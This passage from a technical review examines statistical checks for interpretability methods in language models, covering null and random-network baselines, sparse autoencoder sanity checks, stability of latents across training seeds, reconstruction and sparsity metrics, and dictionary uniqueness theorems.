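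Hennig (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, proposes simulating data that keep every feature of the real data except those that count as clustering. The simulated data would keep, for example, the resemblance between observations that are close in time or space. In language models, the activations for nearby words in a document also often resemble one another, so a baseline that treats every word as independent could make each document look like a concept. Hennig also uses the simulations to estimate the silhouette score expected for each number of clusters, so that an analyst can compare two clusters with ten more fairly.

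In psychiatry, this kind of test changed a conclusion. An influential 2017 study had used brain scans to divide people with depression into four subtypes. Dinga and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis on new data in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, and the silhouette was highest for three clusters, at 0.34. They then ran the same clustering on data simulated from a single bell-shaped distribution. These data had no clusters, yet they scored at least as high 19% of the time (p = 0.19). For the Calinski-Harabasz index, the p-value was 0.45. The original study had not run this test, so its four subtypes might have been arbitrary divisions of a continuum, though the new result doesn't prove that they were.

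*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports that dividing participants into five or more clusters gave significantly higher silhouettes than the same analysis on two baselines, a bell-shaped distribution and data in which each brain-circuit score was shuffled across participants. Shuffling removes the correlations between scores as well as any clusters, so correlations alone could give the real data higher silhouettes. A bell-shaped distribution can keep the correlations, but not skewed scores or unusually many extreme values. Beating both baselines is therefore better evidence of clusters than beating only one, though skewed and correlated data without distinct clusters might still beat both.

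If a researcher tries many layers and numbers of clusters and reports the best silhouette score, the simulation has to include the same search, because the best of many scores is higher than a typical one. With tens of thousands of activations, even a trivial departure from the simulated shape can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters as much as the p-value.

### Dead salmons

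Comparing activations with simulated points can test whether the activations contain structure, but not whether the network learned that structure. Testing for learning requires a different baseline, such as the same network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested so many small regions that some passed by chance.

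Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. They produced one by giving 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. As with the salmon, this happened because they ran many tests, and a standard correction would remove most or all of these results. The problem would be severe for a large dictionary, since testing 16,384 unrelated latents at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 819 false discoveries.

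The correction doesn't help when a random network really does score far above guessing. For these cases, Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. The random networks need no training, so the test takes fairly little compute.

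They list several ways to randomise, including new weights for some or all layers, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. The method has to suit the score being tested. For example, rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a given clustering would have the same silhouette score in every rotated copy as in the original, and p would always be 1, however distinct the clusters were.

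### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained autoencoders on the activations of the normal model and four alternatives:

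- The model at the start of its training, before it had learned anything.
- The model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, which had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the network.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept. Embeddings are the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.
- A control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

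A language model described each sampled latent, then tried to recognise from that description where the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomised networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control in how well the autoencoders rebuilt their activations. In the smallest model, the trained network had a clearer advantage in interpretability.

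Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens activated each latent. They used the entropy of the latent's activity:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of its total activity that falls on token t, among the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, using logarithms to base 2.

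This measure did separate the networks. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained network but stayed low in the randomised ones, where latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. For example, a latent in an untrained network responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, Asics shoes and medical simulators. Another, in a network with random weights, responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov.

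The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. Its latents responded to many tokens with no pattern that the language model could describe. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and good descriptions. The average interpretability score doesn't distinguish this group, since a latent for a single word can score as well as one for an abstract idea. A sophisticated latent could also have low entropy if it responds to one word in only one of its senses.

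### Structure that comes from the input

It would be wrong to conclude that the autoencoders had invented the patterns in the random networks. The word "trainers" really was in the text, and information about it was still present in the activations. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x = Dz

The columns of D are the directions, and z records how much of each is present, with most entries zero. A layer that multiplies the input by a random matrix W produces

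Wx = (WD)z

Because z is the same even though the directions have changed, an autoencoder may still find which ingredients were present. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, and in small experiments, random networks with such steps sometimes made their inputs easier to rebuild from a few latents. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure or also create it.

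A high score on a random network can therefore correctly indicate that the activations contain a pattern, which people may also recognise. But a researcher would be wrong to take the score as evidence that the network learned the pattern or uses it to compute anything useful.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised versions of the network. A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector, so the probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

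In another experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the resulting activations still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, which is clearly not due to chance.

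The layers seem responsible for all the information about location when the score is compared with random guessing, but only for the small improvement when it is compared with the score of a network with trained embeddings and random layers. The model also learned its embeddings during training, so a researcher studying what the whole model learned would need to randomise those too, while one studying the later layers would want to keep them.

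Random networks don't do this well on every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because rare words often correspond to specific meanings. A chess concept such as a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on how the pieces are arranged and has no symbol of its own in the input.

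### Autoencoders with frozen parts

A different kind of baseline keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
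- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so the patterns that activate each latent are largely fixed in advance. The autoencoder learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can turn each of them only slightly. Their cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

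The comparison covered two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, open language models from Google and Meta. The best restricted version came close to the fully trained autoencoder in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing measures how well a single latent can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

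These headline figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder has the best scores for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder has the best score for probing. The full results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma show larger differences:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
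| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Random guessing scores 0.50 in sparse probing. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.50 in editing, because the editing score averages success in changing the target fact and success in preserving the others. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.50 in editing is only about a quarter of the fully trained autoencoder's. On the other layer of Gemma and on Llama, the restricted versions scored 0.48–0.52 in editing, close to the fully trained autoencoders' 0.51–0.53, but this similarity means little because the fully trained autoencoders barely beat 0.50 themselves.

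The frozen encoder is a better baseline than the frozen decoder for interpretability and sparse probing, because both tests depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so that baseline's good probing score doesn't show that random latents can identify concepts. The frozen encoder does worse, achieving about 60% of the fully trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing in probing. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. That share is still surprisingly large for latents with random encoder weights, so a few impressive examples are poor evidence of learning.

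The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees during training. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction. A 37-degree turn can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 latents starting close enough to match a given concept is practically zero. That calculation rules out a perfect match but not a useful partial one. They also tried a stricter cosine similarity limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so much of the performance remained even with little room to learn.

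Across the models and layers for which Korznikov and colleagues report tests, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the non-significant differences may still be real. The results therefore don't show that training an autoencoder is useless, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods rather than autoencoders in general. They recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new design and reporting the difference on each test separately.

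### When two explanations beat the same baseline

Méloux and colleagues argue against waiting for better interpretability methods instead of adding statistical tests to the current ones. Many of the improvements so far, they say, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. They accept that exploratory work can do without formal tests, since its purpose is to generate hypotheses.

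They also argue that even a well-chosen baseline leaves a deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. In their example, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still correct, so A appears to explain the behaviour. If the researcher switches off A instead, B appears to explain it. Both accounts fit the network's behaviour and could easily beat a random baseline, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. The researcher can show that both are incomplete by setting each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output changes to 1 each time, so the network must use both units.

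## Stability across resampled data and repeated training

A clustering or a dictionary can beat a null baseline and still depend on accidents, such as which texts the researcher sampled or the random seed used in training. Researchers measure stability by repeating the analysis and checking whether the same candidates come back, which requires no labels. A pattern that is really in the activations should be stable, but a method's systematic errors can be stable too.

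### Clustering the data again

Stability began as a way to choose the number of clusters. For an algorithm that divides n points into k clusters, von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines instability as

Instab(k, n) = E[d(C, C′)]

Here C and C′ are the clusterings of two independent samples, d is a distance between clusterings, and E is the average over many pairs of samples. Often d is the share of points on which the two clusterings disagree, after renumbering the clusters to match as well as possible. Suppose one clustering labels six points 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and another labels them 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. Swapping the 1s and 2s in the second gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, so the two disagree only on the third point and d is 1/6, or about 0.17.

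Most researchers have only one dataset, so they draw subsamples from it or add noise. The structure may disappear if the subsamples are too small, and any algorithm looks stable if they are nearly identical. Instability also tends to rise with k, the number of clusters the algorithm is asked to find, even when the data have no clusters, so many researchers divide it by the instability of a null baseline.

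Landi, Mandelli and Lombardo (2020) describe *reval*, software for one version of the method. It clusters one part of the data, trains a classifier to predict the cluster labels, and applies the classifier to another part. It then compares the predictions with an independent clustering of that second part. On 1,000 simulated points in five round groups, the disagreement was zero for five clusters, the correct number. The silhouette score also gave five, so this easy case doesn't show that stability adds anything.

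### Three groups that split stably into two

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, studied what stability measures in large samples. Many clustering algorithms try to minimise some quantity, which for K-means is W, the within-cluster variation. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if an algorithm always finds the minimum, and a single clustering of the whole population has the lowest value, the algorithm becomes perfectly stable as the samples grow. Large samples resemble the population, so the same clustering has the lowest value in nearly all of them. The theorem does not require k to be the right number of clusters.

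For example, suppose 100 points lie close to 0 on a line, 100 close to 2 and 100 close to 10, and a researcher runs K-means with two clusters. Merging the groups at 0 and 2 puts their centre at 1, so W is about 200 × 1² = 200. Merging the groups at 2 and 10 puts their centre at 6, so W is about 200 × 4² = 3,200. Resampling the points won't reverse a difference that large, so K-means returns the same two clusters every time, although there are three groups.

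If the three groups were instead at the corners of an equilateral triangle, there would be three equally good ways to merge two of them. The result would then depend on small accidents of sampling, and the researcher could tell from the instability that something was wrong. Ben-David and colleagues proved that this kind of symmetry causes instability. They suspected that any tie for the minimum does, but could not prove it. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetrical, so they concluded that stability is a poor tool for choosing the number of clusters.

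Another of their examples shows how easily this warning can disappear. Suppose half the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16, and the researcher asks for three clusters. K-means has to split one of the two groups, and either split is equally good, so the result varies between samples. If the right-hand group has slightly more points, K-means will split that one every time in large enough samples, so the result is stable even though three clusters are still too many.

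The line without gaps from the previous section is a worse case because k-means always cuts it into k equal pieces, so in large samples the clustering is stable for every k. The two halves of the line have a silhouette of 0.63 and perfect stability, even though the line has no clusters.

Instability can be just as misleading. In the square example of French and legal texts, the two correct splits tie, so K-means with two clusters would split the texts by language in some samples and by subject in others. The result is unstable because both concepts are present and equally strong. If the language direction were slightly longer, K-means would split by language every time and look more trustworthy, even though it would miss subject completely.

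Von Luxburg later gave a more optimistic account, based on how K-means runs in practice. The algorithm starts from random centres and can get stuck before it finds the minimum. When k is too large, different starts tend to split different groups, so the result varies even if the data aren't symmetrical. With the right k and a good way of choosing the starting centres, the result is stable. So far, the proof covers only two groups on a line.

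When k, the number of clusters, is too small, the ordinary K-means algorithm can be stable or unstable. Von Luxburg simulated three equal groups in a plane, two of them 10 units apart and the next closest pair 14 apart. With k = 2, K-means nearly always merged the closest pair, but when she put 60% of the points into one group, the result varied. Stability can therefore help rule out too many clusters, but not too few. She also limits these conclusions to data with around ten clusters rather than a hundred, whereas the studies of BERT and similar models used 600 or 1,000 clusters.

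### An earlier attempt with image models

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers tried stability as a replacement for labels in models that compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They wanted the numbers to be disentangled, with each one controlling a single property, such as an object's position or size. A large study by Francesco Locatello and colleagues had found that disentanglement scores could vary a lot between models with the same settings and training data. Researchers therefore had to choose among their models, but the existing scores all required labels for the true properties.

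Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed selecting models by how well they agree with one another in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They assumed that disentangled models resemble one another, while each entangled model mixes the properties of the data in its own way. Their method trains many models with different seeds and compares them in pairs. A pair scores highly if each number in one model's representation corresponds strongly to one number in the other's and weakly to the rest. A model's score is the median score of its pairs.

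They tested this on 5,400 models. On datasets with known properties, the correlation between their ranking and those of four label-based scores averaged 0.54 among models with the same settings and 0.60 across settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. Agreement between runs therefore predicted a label-based score almost as well as another label-based score did.

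This success depended on the type of model. The standard training objective doesn't by itself favour disentangled solutions, but the way people build these models happens to push them towards particular axes, so good models should learn similar ones. Duan and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other kinds of model.

They also describe two weaknesses. A single good model among many bad ones gets a low score because it agrees with none of them, and models that learn only some of the properties often score higher than models that learn all of them. Selecting for agreement can therefore favour a representation that is clean but incomplete.

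### How many latents come back

Two autoencoders may learn the same latents in a different order, so researchers have to match the latents before comparing the autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

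Two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Within each pair, the autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

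Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the latent was active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the latent for country names. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

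The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, and rose with longer training. Most of the autoencoders in the study used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The older type, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, gave more overlap.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent came back once. Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent comes back. For latent i in one dictionary, the estimated reappearance probability is

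p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

N is the number of other dictionaries, here 95. Xᵢ is the number of them that contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of latent i, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A stable latent must therefore appear in at least 91 of the 95 dictionaries, and an unstable one in at most four.

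The average was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.) These results look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but they come from a smaller model and smaller dictionaries. The rule is also more lenient, because it ignores the encoder.

Stable and unstable latents responded to different things. Typical stable latents were active on reflexive pronouns, on phrases such as "so as to", or on words about uncertainty. Typical unstable ones were active on words starting with "Tor" or containing "wr". A language model wrote descriptions of the latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues gave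 GPT-5 only the descriptions, without explaining what the two labels meant, and it told the two kinds apart 88% of the time.

They then tested how much each kind mattered by masking latents, which means setting their activity to zero before rebuilding the activation. Stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, so the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking the stable latents still reduced explained variance far more. It also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions far more when the researchers put the reconstructions back into the model.

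Four unstable latents together are active more often than one stable latent, so frequency can't explain the difference. Activation strength might explain some of it, because stable latents were more likely to have very high activations. The test also measures average effects across ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in rare situations would barely change the average, even if it were essential there.

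When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still got high interpretability scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. This makes stability better evidence of learned structure than interpretability scores are. The drop is slightly surprising, because in Heap and colleagues' simple model a random layer preserves the sparse components of its input, so one might expect autoencoders trained with different seeds to learn the same ones.

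### The most stable design is not the most accurate

Stability varied with the type of autoencoder in these GPT-2 results. In the JumpReLU design, each latent learns its own activation threshold.

| Type | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
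| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

A researcher who chose by stability alone would pick the autoencoder that reconstructs the activations least accurately. The trade-off isn't strict, because JumpReLU is nearly as accurate as the larger TopK version and has a third as many unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also avoided the trade-off by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. But during that training, some of its latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

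Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that reconstruction improves with much less training data than reproducibility does. The study compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. In one configuration for Gemma-2-2B, a score for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. For a TopK variant on the same model, 2% of the latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

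Most of the latents that failed this test were still somewhat related to the reference. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. A partner with moderate similarity can have a quite different meaning. In one such pair, a language model described the first latent as responding to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds might agree even less.

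### Lost directions in an unchanged space

A latent that fails to reappear may be an artefact, or it may be one of several equally good descriptions of the same thing. Suppose an old and a new dictionary each have three perpendicular directions in the same three-dimensional space, and one old direction lies midway between the three new ones. In the new coordinates it is (1, 1, 1)/√3, so its cosine similarity with each new direction is 1/√3, or about 0.577. This is below 0.7, so the old latent counts as lost, even though the new dictionary can rebuild every activation that the old one could.

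The result depends on the number of directions involved. A direction midway between two new ones has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.707, with each, so it barely counts as found. It has turned by 45 degrees rather than 55, but nothing about the network makes one of these latents real and the other not.

The two dictionaries differ in how sparsely they describe particular activations. The old one can represent one of its own directions with a single latent at strength 1, while the new one needs three at strength 0.577. If that direction often occurs alone in the data, the old dictionary incurs a lower sparsity penalty, and uniqueness theorems for sparse codes build on this kind of advantage. But if the activations spread evenly through the space, neither dictionary has an advantage, and the random seed can determine which one training finds.

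Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. They let 80 features point in any direction and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the unrestricted features almost every time. Latents in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the dictionaries recovered much of the plane itself. Low stability was a fair warning that individual latents in the plane didn't match the true features, but it didn't mean that the plane contained no true features.

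Similarly, the unstable latents in GPT-2 changed from run to run but stayed in much the same region. They effectively used about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary also described the unstable latents in other dictionaries almost as well as those latents' own main directions did.

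That region still spans well over half the dimensions, so this evidence is weaker than in the synthetic example, where the region was a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism for instability but don't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent. Some may be noise. The reappearance probability of an individual latent doesn't show whether its instability comes from this mechanism or from noise.

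### Crowded latents are more stable

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents sharing a small region are more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because the autoencoder can arrange crowded latents in many ways, while an isolated direction should be easier to find again.

They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then trained TopK autoencoders with three seeds on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in both other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in neither. They left out latents that reappeared in only one.

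Lim and colleagues found that in a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Activation frequency, which earlier work had linked to stability, identified the stable latent only 61% of the time. Combining crowding with five other measurements, all from a single training run, raised accuracy to 87%. Once researchers have trained enough autoencoders to fit this predictor, it could save them from training many more. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as one fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it initially did worse than guessing because one measurement had a very different range there, but it reached 77% after the measurements were rescaled.

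Lim and colleagues tested whether the result was an artefact of the matching rule. In a crowded region, a latent might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they compared when the matched latents were active. A stable latent's typical correlation was 0.90 with its best match and no more than 0.03 with its second-best. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. They also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, and no pair of latents then passed the threshold.

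They favor the explanation that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with many latents, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights. They did not test whether the matched latents have the same effect on the model. All the runs also used the data in the same order, which probably made the latents easier to match.

This finding suggests that different label-free scores may disagree. A separation score for latents, like the silhouette for clusters, would favour isolated latents, which are the least likely to reappear. A researcher who required both separation and stability could reject most of the dictionary, and one who averaged the two scores might learn little.

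### The case for putting consistency first

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of sparse autoencoders. If latents change with the seed, other teams can't replicate findings about them, and researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. Consistency also matters when a company trains an autoencoder on private data and publishes only the descriptions. Outsiders can't inspect the data, but they can at least ask whether the same latents reappeared when training was repeated. Finally, people who use latents to steer a model or remove knowledge from it already assume that those latents are well defined.

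Song and colleagues measure consistency as the average similarity between matched latents:

PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

The sum is over the n matched pairs of decoder directions, and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. They reached 0.80 with TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and take this as evidence that high consistency is achievable. The figure is an average similarity, not the share of latents that reappeared. For example, two pairs with similarities of 1.0 and 0.6 average 0.80, but the second would fail the 0.7 test. Most pairs here were fairly close, with about 83% above 0.58.

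Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how well the descriptions of matched latents agreed. The average was 8.3 for pairs with similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

Song and colleagues found TopK to be among the most consistent designs, but Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than ReLU with a sparsity penalty, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The results may differ partly because Song and colleagues tuned each design for the highest consistency score. Their ReLU autoencoder also had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average. The studies also used different layers and dictionary sizes, so it is not yet clear which design is the most stable.

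Some object that an autoencoder only needs to be a useful decomposition. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. They accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but want stronger evidence for claims about causes or safety. Others would rather study larger mechanisms than individual latents. Song and colleagues respond that a mechanism is hard to verify if its latents change with every run.

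These reasons support reporting stability more than they support selecting latents for it. In Song and colleagues' data, the average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. A strict threshold would therefore remove many rare latents, and a safety researcher may be looking for a rare concept, such as an unusual kind of deception.

Their synthetic experiments also include a case where consistency understated how well dictionaries recovered the true features. They trained dictionaries of 160 latents on data with only 80 true features. The dictionaries recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but agreed with one another at only 0.77, because each used its spare latents differently.

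A more serious problem is that all the runs can share a bias. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same answer is perfectly stable. Sparse autoencoders do use the data, but every run has the same training objective. In the earlier example of two quantities that often occur together, the sparsity penalty favours the single diagonal latent whatever the seed. Every run could learn that latent, giving a consistency score of 1, even though it misrepresents what the network had added.

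Song and colleagues report that in their synthetic tests, agreement between runs was a practical lower bound on how well the dictionaries recovered the true features. Such a bound would mean that runs could not agree closely by all making the same mistake. But in the basic version of those tests, the features were active at random, so no two tended to occur together. In real text, concepts such as "doctor" and "hospital" often occur together.

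Retraining can only expose errors that depend on something the researcher changes. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data and their order fixed, so their main comparisons test whether latents depend on the starting weights. A researcher who suspects that the training text or the sparsity penalty has created a latent would have to vary those too. Those results are harder to interpret because some latents should change. For example, if a larger dictionary splits the latent for "bank" by meaning, the original latent counts as lost even though both dictionaries represent the word correctly.

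## Reconstruction, sparsity and tests with known true features

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents, so researchers can score them on both reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers often take good scores on both as evidence that the latents match the true features, meaning the directions that generated the activations. The reasoning, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes it, is that wrong directions should make reconstruction much worse if only a few latents can be active at once. Mathematicians have proved this under certain conditions. Researchers can test what happens when those conditions fail by using synthetic data, for which they choose the true features.

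### Explained variance, L0 and description length

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction reproduces:

Explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the mean activation, and E is the average over the data. If activations have an average squared distance of 10 from the mean and 2 from their reconstructions, the explained variance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

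Explained variance means little without L0, the average number of latents active at once. For example, a dictionary with two opposite latents for every neuron can rebuild any activation perfectly, but it has about as many latents active at once as there are neurons. Researchers therefore usually compare autoencoders at the same L0.

Even the two scores together can mislead. A dictionary with a separate latent for every activation in the data could have an explained variance of 1 and an L0 of 1 just by memorising the data. Description length also penalises the size of the dictionary. It is the number of bits needed to send the activations, counting the dictionary, the active latents and their strengths, and the remaining errors.

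In a simple code, naming one of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. If each strength takes 8 bits, 32 active latents take 32 × 22 = 704 bits per activation. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every name, so the larger dictionary saves bits only if it reaches the same accuracy with at least two fewer latents per activation. The total saved across all activations must also exceed the bits needed to send the 16,384 extra directions.

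The shortest description can still be wrong. Like the sparsity penalty, it favours a single latent for two quantities that always occur together.

### When only one dictionary fits

A small example shows why sparsity can reveal the true features. Suppose a layer has three dimensions and three true features, one along each axis, and exactly two are active at a time. The activations then fill three planes, one for each pair of features. Any other dictionary with three directions, two of them active at a time, has to produce the same three planes. In both dictionaries, each direction lies on a line where two of the planes meet. There are only three such lines, so the two dictionaries have the same directions.

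Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Any method that rebuilds the data exactly, with the right number of latents and at most k active at once, finds the original directions up to their order and scale. The theorem has these conditions:

- Every activation is a sum of at most k true features.
- No two different combinations of up to k features give the same activation. This fails if one feature lies on the diagonal between two others, because an activation along the diagonal then has two explanations.
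- The data contain enough examples of enough combinations.

The last condition can be extremely hard to meet. Hillar and Sommer proved that k + 1 random activations for every possible set of k features are enough. With three features, two active at a time, there are three possible pairs, so nine activations suffice. With 3,200 features, 20 active at a time, the same rule gives about 10⁵³ activations. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

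Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that most combinations of features never need to occur, as long as each feature is the only one shared by all the active sets that contain it. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid and the active sets are the 20 rows and columns, each feature is the only one that its row and column share. These 20 sets are enough, although the proof requires more than 10¹⁴ activations from each. If "doctor" and "hospital" were active only together, neither would be the only feature shared by its sets, so the condition would fail however much data there was.

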